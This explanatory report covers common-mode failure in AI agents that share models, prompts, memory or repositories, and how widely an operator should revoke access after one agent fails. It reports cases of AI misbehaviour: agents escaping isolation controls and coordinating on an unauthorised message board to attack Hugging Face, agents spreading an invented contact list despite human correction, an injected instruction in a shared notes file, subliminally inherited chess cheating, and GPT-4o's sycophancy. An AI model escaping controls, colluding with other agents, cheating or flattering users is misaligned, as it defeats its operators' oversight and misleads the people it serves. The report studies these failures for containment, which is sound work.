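# Common-mode failure in AI agents that share a model or context, and how far a revocation should reach

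## What AI agents share and how they can fail together

An AI agent is an AI model with software that lets it act through tools, accounts and files. An operator's agents make up its fleet, which usually has far fewer distinct parts than agents. Dozens of agents may use one supplier's model, follow the same standing instructions and work in the same code repository. A fault in any of these shared parts can make many agents fail, which engineers call a common-mode or common-cause failure. When the operator sees the first agent go wrong, it must decide which others to stop, often before anyone knows the cause.

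### The parts of an agent

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, lists the components of an agent as a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the software around the model in more detail. It distinguishes the harness, which runs the loop in which the model plans, acts and observes the result, from the scaffold, which adds particular tools, memory and services. An operator tracing a fault needs a slightly longer list than either document provides.

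The first thing agents can share is a model's weights, the numbers, fixed by training, that turn an input into an output. Most agents hold no copy of the weights. The harness sends text to a supplier's computers and gets text back, so agents at unrelated companies depend on the same weights. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agent products as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Only the companies that make those families, and Chinese developers, ran models of their own. Nine of the 30 products let customers choose among suppliers, though that spreads the risk only if customers choose differently. Two models with different names may also be fine-tuned (trained further for a narrower purpose) from the same parent, which is then a shared upstream model for the agents that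 use either one. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that even unrelated models can share weaknesses if they learned from similar data by similar methods.

The system prompt is the standing text the model receives before each task. Companies reuse this text heavily, and some of it is shared between companies. In HubSpot's Breeze, one of the products Staufer and colleagues describe, customers build an agent by filling in a ready-made template, so a badly worded template would reach every firm that starts from it.

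Memory is text that an agent saves in one session and reads in a later one. It may belong to a single agent or to a whole team. Repositories, where an organisation keeps its code and documents, nearly always serve many agents, and they import open-source packages from outside. A system prompt, a memory store and a repository are all shared context whenever more than one agent reads them.

Tools are functions an agent can call, such as searching a database, sending an email or running a command. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 products supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Sharing a protocol links agents less closely than sharing a model, because two agents that support the protocol may never use the same tool. But the protocol makes it easy for thousands of agents to connect to one popular tool server.

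Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems use to recognise an agent. Each agent should have its own, but often does not. Reid and colleagues describe agents that act through a service account also used by several people or teams, so the account alone does not show who authorised an action. Cancelling such an account cuts off everyone who depends on it. Finally, hosting means the machines and platform that run the harness. A single platform may run an operator's entire fleet as well as the fleets of other customers.

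An operator can start many instances of an agent from one specification, which sets the model, prompt and tools. Each instance has its own task and working context. A fault in the specification therefore reaches every instance, while a fault in one instance's working context tends to stay there. Reid and colleagues remark that a workforce of independently minded employees has no parallel to this exact replication. Agents can share such a fault without communicating. In industry consultations up to mid-2026, the same researchers had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols, but they noted that agents working for different people may interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

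### Common-mode failure and its look-alikes

The car industry's safety vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), defines a common cause failure as the failure of two or more elements that results directly from a single event or root cause. The word "directly" excludes cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes another to fail. The entry *common cause failures* (2015) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, adds that people would otherwise consider the items independent, which is why such failures do so much harm to backup systems.

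Usage of "common mode" is less settled. ISO reserves the term for common cause failures in which the elements fail in the same manner. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), taken from the International Atomic Energy Agency, also requires both the same manner and a single cause. Electropedia's *common mode failures* (2024) requires only the same manner, so the causes can differ. An operator choosing what to stop cares about the cause, and failing in the same manner is at best a clue to it. From here on, common-mode failure therefore means the failure of several agents from one shared cause, whether or not they fail in the same manner.

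Some definitions add a time limit. The IADC Lexicon's *Common-Cause Failure* reproduces one, from a standard for storage tanks, that requires the failures to occur within a relatively short time. This limit suits agents less well than tanks, because a flaw in a model can have no effect until an agent receives the input that triggers it. Two agents could therefore fail weeks apart from the same cause.

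In a hypothetical example from *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026), three monitoring agents run on one model family. When the network briefly times out, all three mistake the timeout for a hardware failure and trigger a needless switch to backup equipment, though no agent misled another. An operator who had installed three monitors so that two could outvote a faulty one would have received a unanimous wrong answer. ISO describes a similar problem in a system that compares two temperature sensors and raises a fault if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift together, the comparison detects nothing. Gradient Institute writes that when agents fail together, the failure can be indistinguishable from genuine agreement.

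In a cascade, failure passes from one agent to the next through their outputs, even if the agents had no flaw in common beforehand. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak on a chain made up of a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. The executor and the critic might have been sound and failed only because their input was bad.

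The distinction between a shared cause and a chain appears in other fields too. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) separates a common shock, which reaches all the agents on a shared model, from contagion between agents. It is a preliminary paper that the two Federal Reserve economists wrote in their own names. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists "monoculture collapse" and "cascading reliability failures" as different failure modes. In practice the two can reinforce each other, since an agent that shares the sender's blind spots is less likely to notice the sender's mistake.

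Agents can also fail in the same way by coincidence, which an operator in a hurry may forget. Suppose that two agents send out wrong invoices on the same afternoon, one because a clerk mistyped a price in its task and the other because its currency tool was out of date. The two causes are unrelated, so stopping every agent that writes invoices would not protect anyone from either of them.

In deliberate coordination, agents exchange messages and the failure is what they do together. During internal cyber-security tests in July 2026, agents run by OpenAI got around the controls meant to isolate them and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* reports, citing an investigation by the nonprofit METR, that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately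 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. "Deliberate" here describes the agents' pattern of behaviour, not what, if anything, they intended. The message board is as important to containment as the list of agents that used it.

These categories can overlap. Suppose an attacker slips a malicious instruction into a notes file that many agents read and rewrite. The agents that read the file and follow the instruction fail directly from one cause, so this is a common-mode failure. One of them then summarises its work, including the instruction, and saves the summary in a second file. Agents that have never opened the first file read the second and fail too, as part of a cascade. The order can also be reversed. According to ISO's vocabulary, a cascading failure can itself be the root cause of a common cause failure.

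In mid-2025, one agent's error misled others without any attacker being involved. It happened in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Reid and colleagues recount that another agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with a plausible name in the shared file system. Every agent that then came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, while humans repeatedly told them that there was nothing to find. Because the group mixed models from different companies, a common model cannot fully explain the shared failure.

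Mixed cases like these are harder to clean up. Nagaraj and Lee treat a poisoned dependency (a corrupted component that other software imports) as a common shock, assuming that it hits the whole fleet at a time the agents don't influence. That assumption fails once the agents' own edits determine what the file contains and who reads it next. Deleting the original file would then leave the copies in place, and stopping only its readers would miss the agents that read only the copies.

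Much less is known about how often deployed agents fail together than about the mechanisms. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, warned of correlated failures among agents that use the same base model or tools, and called the empirical evidence from deployed systems limited. The Hugging Face attack came five months later, during a laboratory's tests.

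### Revocation and its scope

Revocation takes away an agent's ability to act by removing its credentials, its tools or its access to its model. A paused agent stops working but keeps all three and can resume. A rollback restores files, memory or software to an earlier state. It can undo damage, but an agent that keeps its credentials and its fault may do the same damage again. The term "recall" comes from the car and aircraft industries, where a manufacturer or regulator acts on every unit with a suspected defect, including units that have worked perfectly. Recalling agents means pausing, revoking or repairing every agent with the suspect part.

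Reid and colleagues recommend giving human reviewers separate authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke tool access and roll back actions not yet final. They also warn that stopping an agent may not stop the sub-agents it has launched, so they propose "recursive shutdown", in which the parent's stop signal also passes to the sub-agents.

The scope of a revocation is the set of agents and permissions it covers. After one agent fails, the operator has to decide which related agents to stop as well. Related agents are those that share a component with the failed agent that could have caused the failure. Stopping a related agent before it has failed is a precautionary shutdown. If the scope is too narrow, faulty agents keep running, but if it is too wide, sound agents are stopped, perhaps including some that the operator needs for the repair.

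Some operators cannot choose which agents to stop. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop the agent in 20 of the 30 products they studied, but none in four products that act autonomously. On some enterprise platforms the only option was to stop all agents or withdraw the whole deployment.

### A fleet of forty

A hypothetical firm runs 40 agents in four groups of ten. Groups A and B use model M1, and groups C and D use model M2. Only groups A and C read a shared instruction file, R.

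| | Reads file R | Does not read R |
|---|---|---|
| Model M1 | Group A | Group B |
| Model M2 | Group C | Group D |

Suppose an agent in group A deletes customer records that nobody asked it to delete. The right scope for a revocation depends on the cause. If the cause was a hidden instruction in an email that only this agent handled, the scope is one agent. If the supplier updated M1 overnight and the new version deletes things too readily, the scope is groups A and B. If a colleague added a careless line about inactive accounts to R, the scope is A and C. If the fault lies in something that all 40 agents use, such as the hosting platform or a common parent of M1 and M2, the scope is the whole fleet.

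A fifth possibility is that the line in R is ambiguous and only M1 misreads it. Neither the model nor the file would cause trouble alone, so the right scope for the revocation would be group A.

Suppose that the firm suspects the model and stops A and B. The price of being wrong varies a good deal with the true cause:

| True cause | Agents exposed to the fault | Sound agents stopped | Exposed agents still running |
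|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's own input | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| Model M1 | 20 (A and B) | 0 | 0 |
| File R | 20 (A and C) | 10 | 10 |
| M1 and R together | 10 (A) | 10 | 0 |
| A part common to all | 40 | 0 | 20 |

In the third row, the firm has stopped the right number of agents, but half of them are the wrong ones. Stopping all 40 would leave no exposed agent at work, but it would idle 39 sound agents if the cause was a single email. Exposed agents also don't necessarily fail, since an agent in group C might read R every day and never meet a task to which the bad line applies.

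The firm may not need to stop any agents. If R is at fault, the firm can withdraw the file from A and C and let them carry on, provided that no agent has copied the bad line somewhere else. But a failure in group A is very little evidence that R is at fault, because group A has both M1 and R. If the first failure had been in group B, where no agent reads R, the firm could have ruled out the file at once, unless another agent had passed its contents along.

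## How shared causes change the chance of joint failure

If two agents each fail on 1% of tasks and their failures are independent, meaning that one agent's failure doesn't help predict the other's, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 of tasks, or one in 10,000. Agents that share a model or instruction file don't fail independently, so multiplying their failure rates gives the wrong answer. Reliability engineers have worked out how much difference shared causes make, first for reactor equipment and then for software.

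### The beta-factor model

The nuclear industry has led the work on common-cause failures, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, which dates the first guideline to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. By 1989, Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues had published a manual, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*.

In the simplest model, a fraction β (beta) of each component's failures comes from a cause common to the whole group, and the remaining 1 − β comes from causes specific to that component. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists temperature, contaminants, miscalibration and improper maintenance as typical common causes. For agents, the equivalent might be a bad model update.

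Take ten agents that each fail with probability p = 0.01, and let β be 0.1. The common cause strikes with probability βp = 0.001, and each agent fails for its own reasons with probability of about 0.009. Two agents fail together if the common cause strikes or if both happen to fail separately:

βp + [(1 − β)p]² ≈ 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

For all ten to fail separately is so unlikely that only the common cause matters.

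| | Independent failures | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures among the ten | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| At least one of the ten fails | 0.096 | 0.087 |
| Two particular agents both fail | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| All ten fail | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.001 |

The expected number of failures is the same in both columns, so an operator who only counts failures per month would see no difference. With a common cause, there are slightly fewer incidents because some failures happen together. About one incident in 87 involves the common cause and disables the whole group. Adding backup agents doesn't help, since the chance of total failure can never fall below βp.

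PTC's *Beta Factor Model* states the model's crude assumption that every component in the group fails whenever the common cause occurs. But a careless line in a shared file might cause only three of the ten agents that read it to fail. Rausand and Lundteigen list the binomial failure rate model as an alternative, in which a shock reaches every component but each one fails only with a certain probability.

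### When some tasks are harder than others

Agents can also fail together when they share no identifiable part. Software engineers saw this in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each answer. They had hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) that this hope was too optimistic. They imagine a large population of programmers who could each write a program to the same specification. For each input x, θ(x) (theta) is the proportion whose programs would get x wrong. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini call this proportion the difficulty of x in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001).

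Now pick two programs at random. On any given input they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows which input will come next, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs:

E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

Here p is the average of θ, which is also the failure rate of a typical program, and Var(θ) is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs from task to task. A variance is never negative, so the joint failure rate is at least p², the rate for independent failures, and equals p² only if every task is equally hard. When tasks differ in difficulty, a failure by the first program is evidence that the task is hard, which makes a failure by the second more likely.

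In an example from Eckhardt and Lee, each of two coins lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

The effect is much larger when a few tasks are very hard. Suppose θ is 0.9 for 1% of tasks and 0.001 for the rest. A single agent then fails on 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00999 of tasks, almost the same 1% as before. Two separately built agents both fail on 0.01 × 0.81 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0081 of tasks, about 81 times the independent rate. When one agent fails at a task, the other also fails about 81% of the time.

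Voting barely helps in this case. With three agents, the majority is wrong on 97% of the hard tasks, and the failure rate drops only from 0.00999 to about 0.0097. With very many voters, the rate rises to 0.01, slightly worse than one agent alone, because extra voters make a wrong majority more likely on any task that more than half the population gets wrong.

Redundancy helps more when no task makes most of the population fail, but still less than it would if failures were independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on two in 10,000 inputs, and only a tenth of programmers get the hardest inputs wrong. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but in this example it takes seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee had no field data on difficulty and chose these figures for illustration.

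Copies of one program are a more extreme case, because they are not separate draws from a population. If they receive the same inputs and always respond the same way, they all fail whenever one does, and β is 1. Agents on a shared model usually differ more, since a model's output can vary by chance and the agents seldom read identical text. Even small differences can prevent joint failures. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software in slightly different states and tolerated 82% of the failures caused by software, because many faults showed up only in particular states.

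### Differences chosen on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's teams all come from one population, so a task that is hard for one team is equally hard for the next. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the chance that a program from method A and a program from method B fail together becomes

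E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same tasks tend to be hard for both methods. If tasks that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and both methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that agent A has the same hard 1% of tasks as before, and that B, built by another method, has a different hard 1%. They now fail together on about 0.000019 of tasks, which is a fifth of the independent rate and more than 400 times lower than 0.0081. A very small overlap removes the advantage over independence. If just 1% of A's hard tasks are also hard for B, the joint failure rate rises to about 0.0001, the independent rate, and if half of them are, it is about 0.004. An operator who adds a second supplier's model therefore needs to know which tasks it fails on, which can't be learned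 from a good overall score.

Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* reaches a similar result for hardware, with operating environments in place of tasks. Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether deliberate diversity is worth its drawbacks. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used diverse software in the A320's flight controls. Boeing decided against it for the 777, because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help catch mistakes in the requirements.

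### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

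Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such tests if failures were independent. Three or more programs failed on 704 of the 1,255, and eight failed on two of them. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level.

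Four students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Yet this mistake made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times. Many of the faults that did cause joint failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. The number of shared flaws is therefore a poor measure of how often programs fail together.

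Redundancy still helped a lot. The average program failed about 700 tests in a million, while the average group of three, voting by majority, failed about 40. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed only about one. However, Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

Supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment, above all Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The critics considered the work a casual class project with a short specification and too little testing, and said it had not followed the N-version method properly. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment in which teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages.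 Of the 82 faults removed before those programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were irrelevant, because independence concerns failures and the published UCLA papers reported no test of independence. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification had prescribed the algorithms in such detail that the versions had little room to differ, whereas their own specification had let the students choose the algorithms. Their programs were also not of low quality, since the failure rates were lower than those published for earlier UCLA experiments.

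Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument on the narrow question of independence. For *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities. According to the reply, that group also rejected independence. The complaint that the programs were small and written by students is fair, but it also applies to the UCLA work. Knight and Leveson had warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and they never claimed that N-version programming was useless.

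The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that the method is attracting interest again because language models have made programs easy to write. If one model writes every version, though, that model is much more like a single programmer than like Eckhardt and Lee's population.

### Pairs of agents and the whole group

It would be convenient to test agents two at a time and work out from the results how often all of them will fail at once. In general this is impossible. Suppose that three agents attempt the same 1,000 tasks, that each fails on 100, and that each pair fails together on 10. Ten is exactly what independence predicts for a pair, so every pairwise correlation is zero. At least three patterns of failure fit these figures:

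| Pattern | No agent fails | Exactly one fails | Exactly two fail | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never all three | 730 | 240 | 30 | 0 |
| Fully independent | 729 | 243 | 27 | 1 |
| One at a time or all at once | 720 | 270 | 0 | 10 |

Testing agents in pairs cannot distinguish these patterns, although the share of tasks on which all the agents fail ranges from zero to one in a hundred. The best pattern depends on how the operator uses the agents. The top row is safest if one working agent is enough. If the agents vote, the bottom row is safest, because the majority is wrong on only 10 tasks, compared with 28 in the middle row and 30 in the top row.

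The same thing happens when the correlations are strong. In the example where 1% of tasks are hard, two agents fail together with probability 0.0081. A beta-factor model with β of about 0.81 matches both this probability and each agent's failure rate. But the chance that ten agents all fail is 0.0081 in the beta-factor model and about 0.0035 in the hard-task example. Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how programs fail together.

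One way around the problem is to calculate the worst case that fits the measurements, without assuming any pattern in how failures coincide. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) does this for pipelines of agents in which every stage has to succeed. Its experiments gave reason to doubt that agents fail independently, because two instances of the same language model both failed on 90% of the missions on which at least one failed.

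Without assumptions about how the stages' failures are related, a pipeline's guaranteed success rate can be zero. This happens in a four-stage pipeline when only the stages' separate success rates are known and they average less than 75%. Measuring more of the stages' joint behaviour can raise the guarantee. On data from four-stage pipelines, going from ten measured quantities to fourteen raised it from about 25% to 41%. Four stages have four individual rates, six pairs and four triples, so the improvement presumably came from adding the triples.

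Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove that when a standard model of dependence has the wrong form, fitting it to more data only narrows the error bars around a wrong answer. The operator cannot tell from the result that the answer is wrong.

### Rare events and attackers

The calculations above assume that β or θ is known, but in practice the operator has to estimate it. Suppose the ten agents with p = 0.01 and β = 0.1 complete 10,000 rounds of work. The operator can expect about 1,000 individual failures, enough to measure p well, but only about ten common-cause events. A count of ten is compatible with a true β anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.18. A different mix of tasks could also give a different β.

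Showing that joint failures are very rare takes even longer. By Littlewood and colleagues' figures, 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands requires about 46,000 consecutive failure-free demands. A cautious operator starts counting again after any change to the software, and so might never finish if the supplier keeps updating the model. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs. Nuclear engineers ease the shortage of data by combining averages from many plants with each plant's own failure rates, which works only if the plants are reasonably alike.

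These models treat failures as a matter of chance, and Eckhardt and Lee explicitly assume that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution. An attacker instead looks for inputs that make agents fail. If 1% of tasks are hard and an attacker finds one, two agents that receive it both fail with probability 0.81, compared with 0.0081 for a random task. Ten agents that receive it all fail with probability of about 0.35. The attacker can also try again with another hard task.

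Deliberate diversity gives some protection, but only if the attacker must send every agent the same input. When agents A and B find different tasks hard, an input chosen to defeat A defeats both with probability 0.0009. If the attacker can send each agent a different input, that probability returns to 0.81.

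## Faults carried by a shared model

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights assign a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same input can produce different outputs. Two agents that send identical text to the same weights therefore draw from the same distribution of outputs, apart from tiny numerical differences between computers. If some of those outputs are harmful, both agents are equally likely to produce a harmful output, even if only one does.

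Suppose that an instruction to tidy up old accounts leads a model to delete live ones in 30% of runs. If ten agents using the model receive the instruction, there is a 97% chance that at least one deletes live accounts, but only about a six-in-a-million chance that all ten do. Typically, about three fail, and an operator who saw the other seven behave well might conclude that the model was sound and the three had their own faults. Repeating the task a few times wouldn't rule out a fault in the model, since a model with this one would still pass five runs in a row 17% of the time.

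Operators can turn down the randomness in a model's sampling, and at the lowest setting the model always picks the most likely token. Agents that share the model and receive the same input then nearly always fail together or not at all.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separated random variation between answers from the error a model repeats on a given question. Small models gave rough estimates of numerical quantities, answering each question several times. The errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, but the correlation was close to zero (between −0.010 and 0.032) once the average error on each question was removed. Asking a model the same question again therefore averages out the random variation but not the model's typical error on that question.

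In practice, the agents' prompts, files and conversation histories differ, and each difference changes the probabilities. An agent whose instructions require a backup before any deletion may never make the mistake. Tools and permissions affect what happens after the model has chosen an action. An agent with read-only access can attempt the same deletion as another agent and do no harm, because the database refuses the command. The fault would then appear in the log of refused commands but not in a list of damaged systems. The agent would become dangerous as soon as someone gave it write access.

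### From parent models to their descendants

Fine-tuning starts from a parent model's weights and adjusts them for a narrower purpose. The new model will probably share the parent's weaknesses unless the extra training happens to correct them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and found similar errors among related models. An image-capable version of Meta's Llama and a related text-only version picked the same wrong option on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

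Relationships between models are not always public. In the same data, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no stated connection between them. Shared ancestry is one possible explanation. An operator with two supposedly unrelated models could check how often their wrong answers match before relying on them to fail independently.

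If a supplier corrects a flaw in a parent model, models that customers have already fine-tuned from it keep the flaw until someone retrains them. A flaw may also come from fine-tuning, in which case the parent and its other descendants don't have it. A failure in one descendant is therefore weak evidence about the rest, but the same unusual failure in two of them suggests that the flaw came from the parent.

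A model can also learn from another model's outputs through distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's text or probabilities. If the teacher's text contains mistakes, the student will learn them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues described a less obvious way for a student to inherit a trait. They instructed a teacher to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student on the numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues report that this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when a Qwen model learned from GPT-4.1.

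*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which rests on the teacher and student sharing a starting point. If the teacher is a slightly altered copy of the student, any training that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's also tends to move its weights towards the teacher's, and the trait comes with them. A model with quite different weights needs different adjustments to produce the same numbers, so the trait is less likely to follow.

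Traits more worrying than a fondness for owls can pass this way. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the teacher tried to cheat in every game of chess against an engine it could beat only by tampering. A student trained on this teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before training. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names, although its training data contained neither names nor French. A developer could not have found either trait by searching the training data.

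Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. But Tang and colleagues found it when they trained all the weights of a much smaller model.

A common parent does not seem strictly necessary either, but it makes a large difference. Among students whose preference for an animal ended up stronger than in any control run, Tang and colleagues found a median increase of 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student started from the same small Pythia model. The median was 0.8 points when the two had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar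 gap for larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that preferred cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, and a Llama student in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models.

An inherited trait can depend on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained one student under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. Under that prompt, 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves, the teacher's favourite animal, compared with only 0.9% under a prompt that called it Qwen. They reasonably conclude that the channel is unstable, but the result also means that a student could pass a safety test under one prompt and misbehave under another.

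After a failure, the first agents to suspect are those whose models share a parent with the faulty model. A model from another family that was trained on the faulty model's outputs is less likely to have picked up its hidden traits, but may still have copied its visible mistakes.

### An update behind an unchanged name

Suppliers often let customers call a model by a dated version, which stays fixed, or by a general name, which the supplier can switch to new weights. When the supplier makes that switch, all agents that call the general name change without any action by their operators. Choosing a dated version avoids unexpected changes, but it also preserves old faults, and suppliers eventually retire old versions.

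OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o is the best-known example of such a change going wrong. On 24 and 25 April, the company replaced the version in ChatGPT with one that flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes this to a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One change used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check.

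The usual pre-release tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery and went ahead with the release. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

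The prompt change was a stopgap. It could go out within hours because it altered only text, but the faulty weights stayed in use until the rollback. Choosing the scope of the rollback was fairly simple for OpenAI, which knew which version was at fault and still had the previous one. A company that had built a product on the version OpenAI kept updating could not have restored the old weights itself.

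The fault was also hard to recognise from a single reply. Praise for a poor plan looks like ordinary politeness, and the change in the model becomes clear only over many conversations. The same would be true of an agent that reviews other agents' work and begins to approve slightly too much of it. However, GPT-4o in ChatGPT was mostly answering people rather than acting through tools. The episode shows how far one update can reach, but it does not measure how often agents that share a model fail together.

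### How often models are wrong together

The most direct measurement for agents comes from Bhardwaj and colleagues, who found, as noted earlier, that two copies of a model shared 90% of their failures. Their main experiment had three arms, each with 6,000 retail and financial missions, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code checked whether each agent had broken a firm rule. The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B, while the second agent's model changed from arm to arm.

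| Second agent's model | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% |
| A smaller model from the same maker | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% |
| A model from another maker (Google's Gemma 3 12B) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% |

Using another maker's model helped, but joint failures were still more than twice as common as they would be if the agents failed independently. The smaller Mistral model failed so often on its own that its results are hard to compare with the others. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also calculated an odds ratio, which divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. The ratio was about 784 for two copies of one model, 131 for two models from one maker and 107 for models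 from different makers. Changing the model therefore weakened the link between the agents' failures, but also changing the maker had no reliable further effect, since the difference between 131 and 107 was not statistically significant.

Some of the joint failures could have been cascades, because the first agent handed its work to the second. However, the pattern also appeared in two smaller experiments in which the agents never saw each other's output. It is less clear how far the result depends on the tasks. All the missions came from six generators, and if a model can't do one kind of task at all, that task alone will produce many joint failures. Agents with more varied work might fail together less often.

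Bhardwaj and colleagues also cite a study by McDonnell and colleagues (2026), in which joint errors were 3.53 times as common as they would be if errors were independent. That study tested other kinds of machine learning, including a random forest, on intrusion-detection and hospital-readmission data, so the figure is not evidence about language models.

Much more data exists on exam questions. Kim and colleagues compared the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on HELM, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Agreement was 2 percentage points higher on HELM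 and 7 points higher on Hugging Face when the two models came from the same company. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

This kind of agreement is measured only on questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how often both fail. Models can also agree because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because it looked attractive.

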